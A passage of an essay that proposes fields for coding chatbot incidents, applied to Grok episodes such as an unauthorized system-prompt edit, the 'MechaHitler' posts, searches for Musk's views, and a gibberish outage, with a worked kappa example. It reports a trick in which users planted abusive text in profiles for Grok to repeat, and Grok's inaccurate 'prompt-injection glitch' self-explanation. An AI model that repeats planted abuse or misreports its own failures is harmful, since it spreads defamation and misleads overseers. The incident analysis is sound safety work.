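| Evidence for the origin | Company statement, partial replication | Company statement, published artifact, partial replication | Company statement, published artifact |

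The May column has "Not reported" because xAI's statement doesn't identify the person who made the edit as an employee, though almost everyone assumes it was one. VERIS would also allow an outsider or a partner. The *ECCAIRS Coding Guide* (Krastins, 2010), a checklist from the European aviation safety agency, states the rule as "Do not invent".

The "Yes" for intent refers only to the edit, not its effects, which removes the ambiguity in the MIT scheme. The only source for the "No" for authorization is xAI's own account. If a manager turned out to have approved the edit, that cell alone would change, and the episode would count as a deliberate configuration with the same symptom and origin.

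The replication for May is only partial because researchers tested a similar instruction rather than xAI's text, and may have used a different model. The copy that Grok generated for Tufekci doesn't qualify as a published artifact because it may be fabricated.

The most contested cell in the July column is training. The column lists a software fault and the system prompt because xAI reported them, and user input because xAI wrote that hostile threads had influenced the bot. xAI denied that the model was the cause, but this is hard to reconcile with Musk's complaint about "garbage" in the model and with the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. A strict coder might leave training out until somebody establishes it as a cause. Marking it "disputed" seems better, because the disagreement is on the record and leaving the cell empty would favor xAI's account.

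The published artifact in that column is the text of the eleven old instructions. xAI's ablations count as a company statement because xAI released no results from them.

The column also leaves out the July 6 line, as xAI did. If that line contributed, the record needs a second set of answers, because xAI intended and authorized it. A record should state who acted and what they intended separately for each change, rather than once for the whole incident. Aviation coders handle this by entering events in time order and linking each one to the aircraft or organization involved. A chatbot record could do the same, though it would be longer.

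For Grok 4, some coders would add the system prompt as an origin, but the table leaves it out because the relevant lines were ordinary. The "No" for intent relies on xAI's comment that deferring to its developers' views wasn't the policy it wanted. If xAI had trained the model to favor Musk, the cell would be "Yes".

The origin a coder chooses also depends on how they word the symptom. Retrieved content doesn't explain why Grok searched for Musk's posts. If the symptom were that Grok took Musk's side, retrieved content would be a plausible origin, because the posts may have shaped the answer. Nobody has shown that they did, so the table lists only the search as the symptom. Many people reproduced the searches, which confirmed the symptom but couldn't show its origin, so the last cell doesn't include replication.

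Because an episode can have more than one origin, a database should report how many episodes involved each origin rather than each origin's share of a total. The three episodes have five origins between them, not counting the disputed origin.

### The profile trick

In August 2026, X users found that they could get Grok to publish almost anything by writing it in their profiles and asking the bot to repeat the profile word for word. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants*, the replies included a call to assassinate Musk and a baseless accusation that he watched child sexual abuse material. Much of the material and some of the accounts later disappeared from X.

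None of the five origins quite fits the profile text. User input covers the request to repeat it, but the abusive words weren't in the request. Retrieved content is closer, but so far that label has covered things like search results and news stories, which the person asking normally can't rewrite. Here the same person wrote the text and asked for it. The record needs a sixth origin, user-controlled content, for text that a user puts somewhere other than the message and the operator's software passes to the model.

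The difference matters for fixing the problem. An operator can stop giving the bot profile text, or filter that text first, without limiting what the bot can find in the news, but no filter on profiles would have kept Grok 4 from finding the "MechaHitler" meme.

With this origin added, the July cell should list user-controlled content as well as user input, because of the hostile threads. Stelzer's experiment with a planted word would also get the new label.

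Most of the other fields are easy to fill in. The people who acted were users, and no report mentions a change to Grok, so the questions about intent and authorization don't apply. xAI presumably chose to let the bot read profiles, but that's part of the normal configuration, like Grok 4's ability to search.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that Grok gave the explanation in the title when users asked, and that neither xAI nor Musk had issued a formal statement. The record's evidence field therefore can't contain a company statement, although a hurried coder might easily enter one, as somebody apparently did with Grok's remarks about the Holocaust.

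The explanation isn't very accurate either. IBTimes UK describes the trick as indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model processes, but by its own account users made the request openly and the profile supplied only the words to copy. Several users got the same result with different text, which is a rough replication, though the surviving evidence is screenshots.

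Coders could reasonably disagree about whether this was a persona failure. Grok did what people asked, and repeating a statement doesn't imply agreeing with it. But the accusations went out repeatedly under the name of a bot that its maker presents as truth-seeking. Coders don't need to settle this to complete the record, because the symptom field can contain "repeated abusive text on request".

### The word salad

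Later that month, some users made ordinary requests to Grok and received strings of unrelated words. One person who wanted a PDF got several paragraphs that began "match it without and your they and two for planets", according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Reports came from a version called Grok Lite from August 19, and none came from Grok accounts on X. Some people still got gibberish after refreshing the page, but TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the problem.

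This probably wasn't a persona failure, because a chatbot has to produce meaningful sentences to depart from its persona. Grok had praised Hitler in fluent English, in the voice of somebody it wasn't supposed to be, while these replies were gibberish with no recognizable voice. Helpfulness is part of the persona, and gibberish isn't helpful. But if that made it a persona failure, a chatbot that was offline for an hour would have one too, and the term would cover every kind of breakdown.

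The episode is still worth recording, with "incoherent text" as the symptom, so that people who count persona failures can exclude it. The scheme Li and colleagues used puts gibberish and off-topic replies in the same failure mode, so a count based on that mode would mix this episode with the May edit.

The record should leave the origin open. The American Bazaar quotes a company statement that blamed "a rare temporary generation glitch" and pointed to a status page on which every service was running normally. "Glitch" could mean a fault in the model or in the software that runs it. The absence of reports from X suggests that the problem was specific to Grok Lite, but that is consistent with either fault. The statement ends "Sorry about the gibberish", which sounds a little like Grok. If Grok wrote it, the evidence field would be empty too.

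### Measuring whether coders agree

Two people filling in this record for the same episode won't always agree. Krastins warns that without common rules, how someone records an occurrence depends heavily on their background and bias. People should rarely disagree about Grok's symptoms, because screenshots settle most questions, but they will disagree more often about origins, especially training.

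The usual test is to give two coders the same documents, have them work separately, and compare the results before any discussion. Both should use the same cutoff date for sources, or a coder who sees a later company statement will appear to disagree with one who didn't. A record can have several origins, so the comparison has to treat each one as a separate yes-or-no question.

Simple percentages overstate the coders' reliability, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

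In an invented example, two coders decide for 100 records whether the system prompt was an origin. Both answer yes for 20 and no for 60, and each alone answers yes for another 10. They agree on 80 percent of the records. Each answers yes 30 percent of the time, so they would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58 percent. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), about 0.52.

The difference between percent agreement and kappa is clearer for rare labels. Suppose two coders check 100 records for tampering. Both mark one record, each marks two more that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 95. They agree on 96 percent of the records, but kappa is only about 0.31, and they agree on one of the five records that either of them marked. Tampering with prompts is probably rare, so a database that published only percent agreement would make an unreliable label look reliable.

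Aviation researchers have used this method to improve a scheme as well as evaluate it. American Institutes for Research's *Taxonomy Development for ASAP* reports two rounds of rating for a safety taxonomy, in June and August 2004, with kappa figures for each category and a list of issues resolved after each round. The maintainers of a chatbot database could do the same with a few dozen records; three Grok episodes would be far too few. They could then have a language model code the same records and compare its codes with each person's.

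Two coders who read the same xAI statement may agree perfectly on an origin that xAI got wrong. Agreement figures are therefore most useful next to the evidence field, which shows how many records rely only on a company's own account.

### Empty cells and old labels

The authorization field depends on the company's answer more than any other field does, and the people who fill in the record can't make a company reply. Krastins tells aviation coders to go back to the source when a required fact is missing, and the sources in his system include airlines, airports and maintenance firms, which also enter data themselves. A volunteer who writes to xAI may get no reply, as happened to reporters in May 2025.

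Many cells will therefore stay empty, and it matters why. Krastins allows "UNKNOWN" only if someone looked for the information and established that it can't be obtained, while a blank means that work remains or the information isn't available. VERIS is looser. Its software includes a script that inserts "unknown" wherever validation requires it, so the word may mean only that nobody filled in the field. In chatbot records, an automatic "unknown" would hide whether the company refused to answer or the coder never asked.

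Extra fields make all of this worse. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau holds that a fairly simple scheme greatly improves its data quality, according to its *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*. If volunteers have time for only two fields, symptom and origin are the ones to keep, because the others mostly record how sure the coder is about the origin and who was behind it.

Even a full record goes out of date. A careful coder working on July 9, 2025 would have entered the line about politically incorrect claims as the origin of the Hitler posts, and had to revise that entry three days later. Krastins has coders add new information to the narrative, or to an additional one if necessary, and then revise the coded fields to match. A chatbot database should also keep the old answer and its date. Otherwise nobody could work out how often first explanations turn out to be wrong,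 or which companies' explanations change most.

The categories also change. Aviation had no code for bird strikes until 2008, so coders filed them under "other", and CAST/ICAO suggests that users relabel the old ones. If a database added user-controlled content as an origin after August 2026 without relabeling its older records, such failures would seem to have started then, although Grok had been copying hostile threads for more than a year.
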